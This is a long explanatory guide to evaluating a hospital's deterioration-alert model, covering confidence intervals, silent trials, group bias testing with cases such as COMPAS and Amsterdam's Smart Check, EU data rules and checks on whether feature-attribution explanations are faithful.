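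The next measure is the number of alerts per day on each ward. The average across all wards is 27 a day, but chance alone would produce 35 or more about once every three or four weeks, even if exactly 10 patients deteriorated every day. A model that scores patients every 15 minutes can also flag the same person repeatedly. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

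### How certain the figures are

Each figure needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. In the example, 100 days give 20,000 scored patient-days and 1,000 events. The usual 95% interval for a sensitivity of 80% is

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 80% ± 2.5 points.

The denominator is the number of events, so the other 19,000 patient-days do not make the sensitivity any more certain, although they do determine the specificity to within half a point. Ten days of data would include only 100 events. The sensitivity would then be uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the hospital could not distinguish the model's sensitivity from that of its old rule.

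This formula treats every patient-day as independent, but the same patient appears on several days. Dutta and colleagues accounted for repeat visits by the same patient by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, recalculating the result for each and seeing how much it varies. The resulting intervals are usually somewhat wider than the formula's.

Scoring the same patients with the model and the old rule also makes the comparison more certain. Suppose that out of 300 deteriorating patients, 45 are found only by the model and 15 only by the rule. The model detects 10 percentage points more of them, with an interval of about 5 to 15. If the hospital tested each method on a different set of 300 deteriorating patients, the interval would run from about 3 to 17.

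### When the event becomes rarer

A formula gives the drop in precision when the event becomes rarer but sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate,

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

On an average day on the wards, *p* is 5% and the precision is 30%. If only 5 patients deteriorate each day, the model finds 4 of them and raises 19.5 false alerts among the other 195, so precision drops to 17%. The nurses' workload would hardly change, since daily alerts fall only from 27 to between 23 and 24, but fewer of their visits would be worth making.

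The hospital can use this formula to make a first estimate of the model's precision on its own patients from the supplier's sensitivity and specificity. The estimate can be wrong because sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. In the table above, sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, so the formula would give a higher precision at Michigan if sensitivity and specificity were the same at both. Precision was actually lower at Michigan, 13% against 20%, because the model raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis there, compared with only 4% at MetroHealth.

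### Running a silent trial

A silent trial tests the model on data as they arrive, whereas staff have had time to complete and correct past records. The fictional hospital connects the alert to the live feed and keeps the model version and threshold unchanged. The model scores every eligible patient at the same hour each day, and a separate team stores each score with the exact input values and the time they arrived. Ward staff do not see the scores or alerts, and work as usual. Once the outcomes are known, the team compares them with the scores and checks a sample of outcomes against the patients' notes.

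*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* bases the length of the trial on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. In the example, 300 events occur in 30 days. If the model flags 240 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75.5% to 84.5%. The lower bound is just above the 75% in claim 1.

The most dramatic failure in these sources came from a difference in image file formats. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for both hardly helped. The training images had been JPEG files, while many of the new ones were PNG files.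 When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and, because they had used the first trial to make the repair, ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91.

Late and missing inputs do less obvious damage. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, built two models at a London hospital trust to predict which surgical patients would need intensive care. One used routine measurements, and the other added information from booking and assessment forms. The fuller model forecast bed demand at least as well on past data, where those forms were 85–95% complete. In live use the forms were only 45–55% complete, and the simpler model did better at all three sites. The missing forms are a likely explanation, although the live test lasted three weeks and included only 81 admissions to intensive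 care, so the ranking could change with more data.

The same trial shows why the old method needs a live test too. In past records, the trust's existing booking system appeared to identify 80% of the patients who went to intensive care, but in live use, one day before surgery, it identified 61%. A hospital that compared a new model's live results with its old method's results from completed records would underrate the model relative to the old method.

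Mismatched units can also show up at this stage. If the feed sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius, a range check will catch the error, since no patient has a temperature of 98.6°C. A weight of 150 is plausible in both pounds and kilograms, so staff can find a mismatch in weight units only by comparing the average weight in the live feed with the average in the training data.

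When the live results are worse, the team can find out whether the patients or the data feed changed by later extracting the same patients' data again from the research database and rescoring them. Any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the data feed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this for a model of a hospital-acquired gut infection that they had run silently for a year at Michigan. They traced most of the performance gap to the feed, and less of it to changes in patients or care. The AUROC was 0.767, against 0.778 the year before, a difference well within chance. The evidence for a real decline comes from the Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, which worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

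### What a silent trial cannot measure

Nobody responds to a hidden alert, so the trial cannot show whether nurses will answer alerts promptly, ignore them or neglect other patients. Good results also don't establish that patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improved outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert, but the hospital may also have begun to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert had no effect. The fictional hospital therefore needs the nurse exercise in claim 5 and a cautious first release to a few wards.

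The trial is also not entirely silent if an older alert is still running, because staff act on that alert. Suppose the old rule flags 7 of the 10 deteriorating patients, and nurses rescue 2 of those 7 before they reach intensive care. The records now show 8 deteriorations, of which the rule found 5, so its measured sensitivity falls from 70% to 63%. If the model had also flagged the 2 rescued patients, its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 75%. Both figures fall because the rule's successful alerts removed cases from the records, and the rule's falls further. Switching the rule off for the trial would remove this bias but put patients at risk, so it is better to review the notes of patients whom the rule flagged and staff treated early.

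Silent trials vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what had happened to patients, or studied how people would use the tool. Such trials had no formal guidelines, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, still calls the methods "not yet standardised".

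### How many hospitals test their models

The national survey by Chang and colleagues asked US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 whether they had evaluated them:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About half of the invited hospitals responded, and they reported on their own practices. The survey did not measure how thorough their checks were. Healthcare Dive, citing a study in *Health Affairs*, gives lower figures, with 61% of hospitals testing accuracy on their own data and 44% testing for bias. These are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues found for "all or most models" in 2023, so the difference between the two sources probably comes more from how they define testing than from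 what hospitals do.

Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive. Small hospitals also have less data to test with. A hospital with one deteriorating patient a day would need 300 days to collect the 300 events that the fictional hospital sees in a month.

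## Testing for bias between groups

A model that passes its local test with a sensitivity of 80% can still miss far more patients in one group than in another. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias as a difference in a model's results or performance, intended or not, that may lead to different outcomes or shares of resources between groups. The paper also notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias, so the fictional hospital has to choose its own measures and write them down before it sees the results.

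### Starting from the harm

The choice of measure depends on which errors harm whom. On the ward, a missed patient gets care hours late, while a false alert means a short visit from a nurse. Staff therefore compare sensitivity between groups first. A city that screens benefit claims for fraud compares false alert rates first, because a false alert there puts an innocent person under investigation.

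Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients belong to a minority, group B, and the rest to group A. The 100 days of past records contain 18,000 scored patient-days for group A and 2,000 for group B, and 5% end in deterioration in both groups. In the formulas, TP is the number of correct alerts, FP is the number of false alerts, FN is the number of patients who deteriorated without an alert, and TN is the number who had no alert and did not deteriorate.

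| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 729 / 900 = 81% | 71 / 100 = 71% |
| False alert rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1,710 / 17,100 = 10% | 190 / 1,900 = 10% |
| Calibration ratio | sum of predicted probabilities / (TP + FN) | 918 / 900 = 1.02 | 82 / 100 = 0.82 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 729 / 2,439 = 30% | 71 / 261 = 27% |
| Alert rate | (TP + FP) / all patient-days | 2,439 / 18,000 = 13.6% | 261 / 2,000 = 13.1% |

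The model missed 29 patients in group B. At group A's sensitivity it would have missed 19, so the gap leads to one more late rescue every ten days. A hospital that compared only alert rates, or only precision, would find almost nothing wrong. The calibration ratio shows that the model underestimated risk in group B, predicting 82 deteriorations when 100 occurred, yet patients who stayed well set off false alerts just as often as in group A. This suggests that the model misses some warning signs in group B's sickest patients.

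### Choosing the groups

Tests for bias usually start with age, sex, ethnicity, disability and language, partly because the law often forbids discrimination on these grounds. Income should be tested too. The readmission paper cites studies in which models that predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks did worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. For each group, staff should be able to describe how the model might fail its members. For example, a patient who doesn't share a language with the nurses may report fewer symptoms, so less goes into the notes. An oxygen sensor that reads too high on darker skin would hide a falling oxygen level from the model.

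Other groups have nothing to do with personal characteristics. The alert may work less well at one hospital site, for patients admitted at night, or on a ward with older monitors. For the infrared inspection of composite panels, the groups might be camera types and panel materials, and for the corrosion planner, the climates in which aircraft are based. A performance gap between such groups is often easier to fix, for example by replacing the older monitors. It can also explain a gap between groups of people. If most patients in group B are treated on the ward with older monitors, replacing those monitors may help them more than changing the model.

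Combinations of groups matter as well, because a model can work for women overall and for group B overall but fail women in group B. But each further split leaves less data. If 20 of group B's 100 deteriorations occurred among women over 75, the sensitivity for those women would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A hospital that compares twenty groups with everyone else can also expect about one of them to show a "significant" gap by chance, even if the model works equally well for all of them. The hospital therefore chooses a short list of groups in advance and gives a reason for each. Where a group is too small to measure, a doctor reads the notes of every patient in it whom the model missed.

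### How certain the gap is

The 95% interval for the difference between two sensitivities combines the uncertainty of both:

10 points ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 900 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100), or about 10 ± 9 points.

The true gap could be anything from about 1 to 19 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B, whose term under the square root is twelve times as large as group A's, so more data on group A would hardly help. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the hospital needs (9.26 / 5)² ≈ 3.4 times as much data, or about 340 days' worth, to narrow the interval to 5 points either way. As before, repeated records from the same patients make the real interval somewhat wider.

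A smaller test can make the model look fairer. In the 30-day silent trial, the model might catch 219 of 270 events in group A and 21 of 30 in group B, a gap of 11 points with an interval from about −6 to 28. Because the interval includes zero, a report could correctly state that the trial found no significant difference between the groups, even though the data are compatible with a gap of 28 points. That statement means only that the test could not rule out a gap of zero, and a test with very few patients can rarely do so.

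The remedy is to set a margin in advance and require evidence that the gap is smaller. Claim 3 in the hospital's table allows a group's sensitivity to fall up to 10 points below the overall figure. Group B's sensitivity is 71%, against 80% overall. That 9-point shortfall is within the margin, but its interval runs from about 1 to 17 points. The hospital should accept the claim only when the whole interval lies below 10. Until then, it should treat the claim as unproven, collect more data and give group B some extra protection. This rule gives the hospital a reason to test on more patients, because it cannot prove the claim with too few.

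Even if the true shortfall were only 4 points, it would take about six months of data before we could expect the interval to fit under the margin, as the rule requires. A single quarterly figure for group B is based on some 90 events and varies by about 9 points either way, so the quarterly check in claim 3 works better on a rolling year of data. Someone should also be willing to justify the margin to the patients it affects, because a ten-point shortfall means one more missed patient in group B every ten days.

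### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

Groups A and B deteriorate equally often. When groups differ in how often the event occurs, a model cannot in general be equally fair to them by every measure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patient-days on the medical wards end in deterioration, but only 50 of 1,000 on the surgical wards, and that the model has the same error rates on both:

| | Medical wards | Surgical wards |
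|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts (sensitivity 80%) | 80 | 40 |
| False alerts (10% of the others) | 90 | 95 |
| Precision | 80 / 170 = 47% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

An alert now means a 47% risk on one kind of ward and a 30% risk on the other. To give it the same meaning on both while still finding 40 surgical patients, the model would have to raise 45 false alerts there instead of 95. Its false alert rate would then be 4.7% on the surgical wards and 10% on the medical ones. Alexandra Chouldechova's version of the result rests on the arithmetic that ties these quantities together. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate,

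false alert rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but a different *p*, their false alert rates must differ.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the probabilities themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless two groups have equal event rates or prediction is perfect, a model cannot be calibrated in each group and also give both groups the same average score among people who have the event and the same average score among people who do not. Calibration means that the 1,000 probabilities on the medical wards must add up to 100, and those on the surgical wards to 50. Suppose patients who deteriorate get an average score of 40% on both. On the medical wards their scores add up to 40, which leaves 60 to share among the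 900 patients who stay well, an average of 6.7%. On the surgical wards their scores add up to 20, which leaves 30 for 950 patients, an average of 3.2%. Patients who stay well on the medical wards therefore get, on average, about twice the score of those who stay well on the surgical wards.

The conflict grows with the difference in event rates, so it may be too small to matter when the rates are close. Groups A and B have the same rate, so the hospital cannot attribute the 10-point gap between them to this conflict.

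### Which measure to prefer

The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica found that its error rates differed by race. As *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) recounts, black people were falsely rated as high risk significantly more often than white people. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered, also correctly, that it was calibrated, so that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of skin colour.

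People who argue for equal error rates are concerned with those the score gets wrong. A person wrongly rated likely to reoffend gains nothing from knowing that the score is calibrated. Those who favour calibration think instead of whoever has to act on the score. If 20% meant different risks for different groups, a nurse would have to know a patient's group to interpret the number, and the threshold would set a different standard of care for each group. Equal alert rates have fewer defenders in medicine, because a group that falls ill more often ought to get more alerts. In employment, however, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb is that no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's.

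Loftus, Russell and colleagues object to both sides of the COMPAS dispute in a 2018 review, which appears in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* by Stoyanovich and Wood. They argue that if the recorded outcomes are already biased, for instance because police are quicker to report parole violations by minorities, a model can satisfy either measure and still preserve that bias.

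There is a strong case for putting sensitivity first in a safety alert, because the worst error is failing to send anyone to a patient who is deteriorating. However, sensitivity can differ between groups even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If group B's patients tend to deteriorate suddenly, with few early signs, the model will give them lower scores and miss more of them. Retraining may not close that gap, because it reflects how hard these cases are to predict. The hospital still has to protect those patients, perhaps by observing them more often, and comparing calibration by group helps it tell whether the gap comes from this difficulty or from miscalibration.

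A measure of equality such as Claim 3 also needs a minimum sensitivity for each group. Without one, the hospital could close its gap by letting group A's sensitivity fall to 71%, which would lead to 90 more missed patients in 100 days and help nobody.

### When the label is biased

All of these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and that comparison can mislead when the recorded outcome stands in for something else. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict the next year's medical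 costs.

The model was fair as a prediction of cost but badly biased as a prediction of need. Among the riskiest 5% of patients, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of predicted risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their blood pressure, diabetes and kidney results were also worse. The bias arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The model did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have solved the problem.

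To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a more practical test, they trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of risk when the model was trained on cost, and 26.7% when it was trained on active chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the label alone. After the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, the team replaced cost with an index combining cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Doctors could overrule the original model, but they had corrected only a small part of the bias.

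Transfers to intensive care could bias the ward alert's label in the same way. Suppose doctors are slower to transfer patients from group B, and 20 who deteriorated over the 100 days stayed on the ward and survived. The records list these patients as not having deteriorated. If the model flagged 5 of them, its true sensitivity in group B is 76 of 120, or 63%, but the hospital measures 71%. A model trained on such records would also learn to rate such patients as low risk.

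Calculations on the same label will not reveal this bias. Staff need a second outcome that depends less on the suspect decision, such as calls to the emergency team, a fixed set of dangerous vital signs, or a blind review of notes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a screening method on the cost example and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the less biased label. That method still needs a better label to choose from. Adding more inputs is not a safe substitute for a better label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this issue on the same case. An input such as past visits to specialists may improve a forecast of cost because it captures who has access to care.

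### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications involved most of these problems. A caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city gave journalists code, documents and results by group, and their findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

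The model scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, whose results depended partly on the investigators' own judgement. The first version produced these figures:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
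| Share of flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship by three of the measures, but a larger share of its flags on Dutch citizens were wrong. The figures imply that investigators had found something in about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones, and this difference is why the measures gave opposite results. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of each whole group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

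In 2022, tests on recent applications showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Engineers then reweighted the past cases in the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. They did the reverse among the rest. The nationality gap almost disappeared. The city's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

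In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold would explain the extra flags, but it would not explain why the bias reversed.

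Chance may explain part of the reversal, and neither account gives confidence intervals. If, for example, the model had wrongly flagged 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 6 percentage points. The pilot was probably too small to show either that the repaired model was biased against women or that it was fair, and the city needed to show that it was fair.

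In November 2023, the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said that a model with such bias would have been very hard to justify. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision with its own bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He had warned that balancing nationalities overall could still leave migrant women worse off. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that a fraud rate of around 3% did not justify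 such a tool.

The journalists found that parents, a group the city had not checked, were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting made this worse. The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but it does not show that less bias by one definition always means more by another, as Lighthouse Reports suggests when it compares the work to whack-a-mole. A model that becomes better at recognising illness in group B can improve its sensitivity, precision and calibration together.

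### Repairing a gap

The right repair depends on the cause. Using a better label has the strongest evidence (Obermeyer and colleagues) and does not require treating patients differently by group. More training data can help if the developer had too few patients like those in group B, but not if the label is biased, because the model will then learn the same error more precisely.

Retraining a model with new weights can close a gap between groups on the data used to adjust the model but open another on other data, as happened in Amsterdam. After retraining, the ward alert would need a new silent trial on new patients, and the hospital would need to check every listed group again. The hospital should also calculate the old scoring rule's results for the same groups, since the rule may have a larger gap than the model.

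Separate thresholds for each group work fastest. Suppose a lower threshold for group B raises its sensitivity from 71% to 81% and its false alert rate from 10% to 16%. Over 100 days, the model finds 10 more patients and raises 114 more false alerts, so nurses answer a little over one extra alert a day, and the total stays below the 30 that claim 2 allows. But two patients with identical readings now get different care because of their group. Loftus and colleagues note that equalising outcomes between groups can require such unequal treatment, and that the law prohibits it in some cases. A hospital should take legal advice before it sets a threshold by ethnicity. A threshold that differs by site or type of monitor causes far fewer problems. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids unequal treatment but produces many more false alerts.

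The hospital can also restrict the model's use and return group B to the old rule, but this helps only if the rule works better for them. If the rule finds 68 of their 100 deteriorating patients, the restriction would remove the bias from the model's statistics, but the hospital would miss three more patients than with the model. Under Claim 3, the hospital instead adds nurse rounds, which increase the protection patients already have. If the group is defined by ethnicity, the hospital could avoid singling patients out by adding rounds on the wards where the gap is largest, or for every patient whose score is just below the threshold.

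### Gaps that open after release

A model that treats groups alike when it is deployed may not do so a year later, and the change may barely show in the overall figures. If sensitivity in group B fell from 71% to 61%, the hospital's overall sensitivity would drop only from 80% to 79%.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when a label shift, a change in how common the event is, differs from group to group, error rates that were equal in training stay equal in use, whereas equal alert rates may not. If influenza doubled group B's deteriorations from 100 to 200, the model would still catch 71% of them, but its alert rate for the group would rise from 13.1% to 16.1%. A hospital that monitored alert rates would wrongly suspect a new bias. The measure that Amsterdam chose can drift in the same way, because it depends on how many people in each group have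 nothing to investigate. Error rates can also diverge if a new treatment or monitor changes what illness looks like in the data, which the proof does not cover.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed a lending model across several test years. One measure of the gap between racial groups ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points, with the largest swings in 2020–2021. Recalibrating the model by group narrowed the difference in approval rates by 2.6 points on average without changing the AUROC. The paper concludes that shifting inputs directly affect fairness, but its evidence is a correlation, and conditions in the worst years came partly from a simulated recession. The results are therefore stronger evidence that such gaps can change than of what causes the change.

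Few researchers have tested alarms for changes in the gap in error rates between groups of patients. *KAISEN* (2026) monitors this gap with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit. The paper reports how long the method runs before a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change. It describes the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool. Any such method will be slow for group B, which has only one deterioration a day.

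### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare groups by ethnicity, the hospital has to know its patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law puts ethnic origin, health and some other facts in special categories and restricts their use. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, added in 2026, extends this permission to deployers such as the hospital, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to the recitals, the reason is that deployers' own actions can also cause bias.

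The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and it has six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
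- its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessary". The Council and the Parliament both tightened it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the whole approach, arguing that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, when it should have placed stronger duties on developers and users to correct bias.

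The final text partly supports that complaint. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for deployers. The hospital may test the alert by ethnicity, but that article does not require it to.

The conditions also affect how the hospital can test. No other party may see the data, so the hospital cannot send patients' ethnicity to its supplier. Amsterdam dealt with a similar restriction by running the journalists' tests itself and returning only the totals for each group. The duty to delete the data is harder to combine with continuing checks. It also makes a permanent ethnic threshold difficult to justify as bias correction, because the threshold needs every new patient's ethnicity. After deleting the individual entries, the hospital can still keep each group's monthly totals of scored patient-days, deteriorations, correct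 alerts, false alerts and predicted risk. These totals are enough to recalculate every measure in the first table, but if group B has only one missed patient in a month, they could still identify that person.

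## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

The earlier tests measure how often the ward's alerts are correct, but they don't show why a particular alert went off. Suppose the supplier's screen lists three inputs beside each alert, such as lactate, breathing rate and age, as the reasons for the score. The explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's output. Doctors may find three plausible reasons convincing even if the model hardly used them, so an assessor has to check the explanation against the model. Whether the explanation helps a nurse make better decisions is a separate question.

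### Three kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A nurse can check the hospital's old points rule on paper, and people can read a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules directly.

For more complicated models, the usual approach is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. An older method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, with the copies closest to the real record counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In their general forms, both methods only require running the model,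 so a hospital can use them without the supplier's code.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the output, for example "with a normal lactate, this patient would not have set off an alert". Anyone who can run the model can verify this by changing the value. One alert usually has several true counterfactuals. They describe how the model would respond to a change, which may differ from how the patient would respond. Entering a lower lactate would lower the score, but a drug that lowered lactate would not necessarily cure the infection that had raised it.

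### Dividing a prediction between two inputs

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 5% with neither lactate nor breathing rate known, 11% with lactate only, 9% with breathing rate only and 21% with both. Together, the two inputs add 16 points. Lactate adds 6 points if it comes first (from 5% to 11%) and 12 if it comes second (from 9% to 21%). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

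lactate: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points

breathing rate: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points

With *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half. With 30 inputs, there are more than 500 million groups for each input, so software usually estimates the values or uses the structure of the model to simplify the calculation.

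Lactate alone adds 6 points and breathing rate alone adds 4. The other 6 points appear only when both are abnormal, and the formula splits them equally, giving 9 and 7. A doctor who sees only those two numbers cannot tell that the combination mattered, which they might want to know.

The answer also depends on what value the software substitutes for an input that is "not known". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero, the population average and samples from the training data among the common choices. Suppose the 5% starting risk is that of a typical ward patient with normal lactate and normal breathing. A hospital could instead compare the patient being assessed with a typical patient on the respiratory ward, who has normal lactate but breathes just as fast. The starting risk is then 9%, lactate receives all 12 remaining points, and breathing rate receives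 none. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why the patient's risk is higher than a typical ward patient's, and the second why it is higher than a typical respiratory ward patient's.

Inputs that tend to rise together complicate the choice. Given only the high lactate, the software can fill in either an average breathing rate or the faster rate usual in patients with high lactate. The faster rate might raise the "lactate only" prediction from 11% to 15%. If the same approach raised "breathing rate only" from 9% to 11%, lactate would receive 10 points and breathing rate 6. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which vital signs are not. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which anyone who publishes attributions should state. The hospital should record its comparison patients for the same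 reason. If the supplier changes them in a software update, every explanation can change while the model stays the same.

### Tests an assessor can run

The most direct test is to replace the listed inputs with typical values and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation lists the wrong inputs. In the example, replacing lactate lowers the risk from 21% to 9%. The assessor can also do the reverse, keeping the listed inputs and replacing the others. If the explanation listed only lactate, this would lower the risk from 21% to 11%, so lactate alone does not account for the score. Researchers call this second measure "sufficiency". It concerns only the model's score, so an explanation that does well on it may still not be enough for a nurse to recognise a wrong alert.

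The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives a patient a 21% risk because lactate and breathing rate are both abnormal. It would give 9% for the patient's age alone, and 5% otherwise. Removing lactate lowers the risk to 9%, while removing age changes nothing, so the first test ranks an explanation that lists lactate above one that lists age. Keeping only lactate gives 5%, while keeping only age gives 9%, so the second test ranks them the other way round. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures, including these two, can all rank explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation claims. The assessor should remove the inputs to check an on-screen claim that "without these, there would have been no alert", and keep only those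 inputs to check a claim that "these were enough to cause the alert".

Replacing values can also create patients who could not exist, and a model's response to them may mean little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a rule for language models that is also useful here. An explanation counts as faithful only if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes, and those changes are of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. A model trained on records with missing laboratory results can handle a blank lactate, but the blank can carry information because it may reflect a doctor's judgement that the patient did not need the test.

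Other tests check how explanations change. If the developer shuffles the outcomes in the training data and retrains the model, it can no longer learn what deterioration looks like, so its explanations should change. If the assessor alters a breathing rate by one breath a minute and the score barely moves, the explanation should barely change either. Retraining on the original data with a different random seed shows whether the listed reasons would stay the same in the next release. If they change, staff should not treat them as facts about the illness. The explanations may still be faithful, since two equally good models may actually use different inputs.

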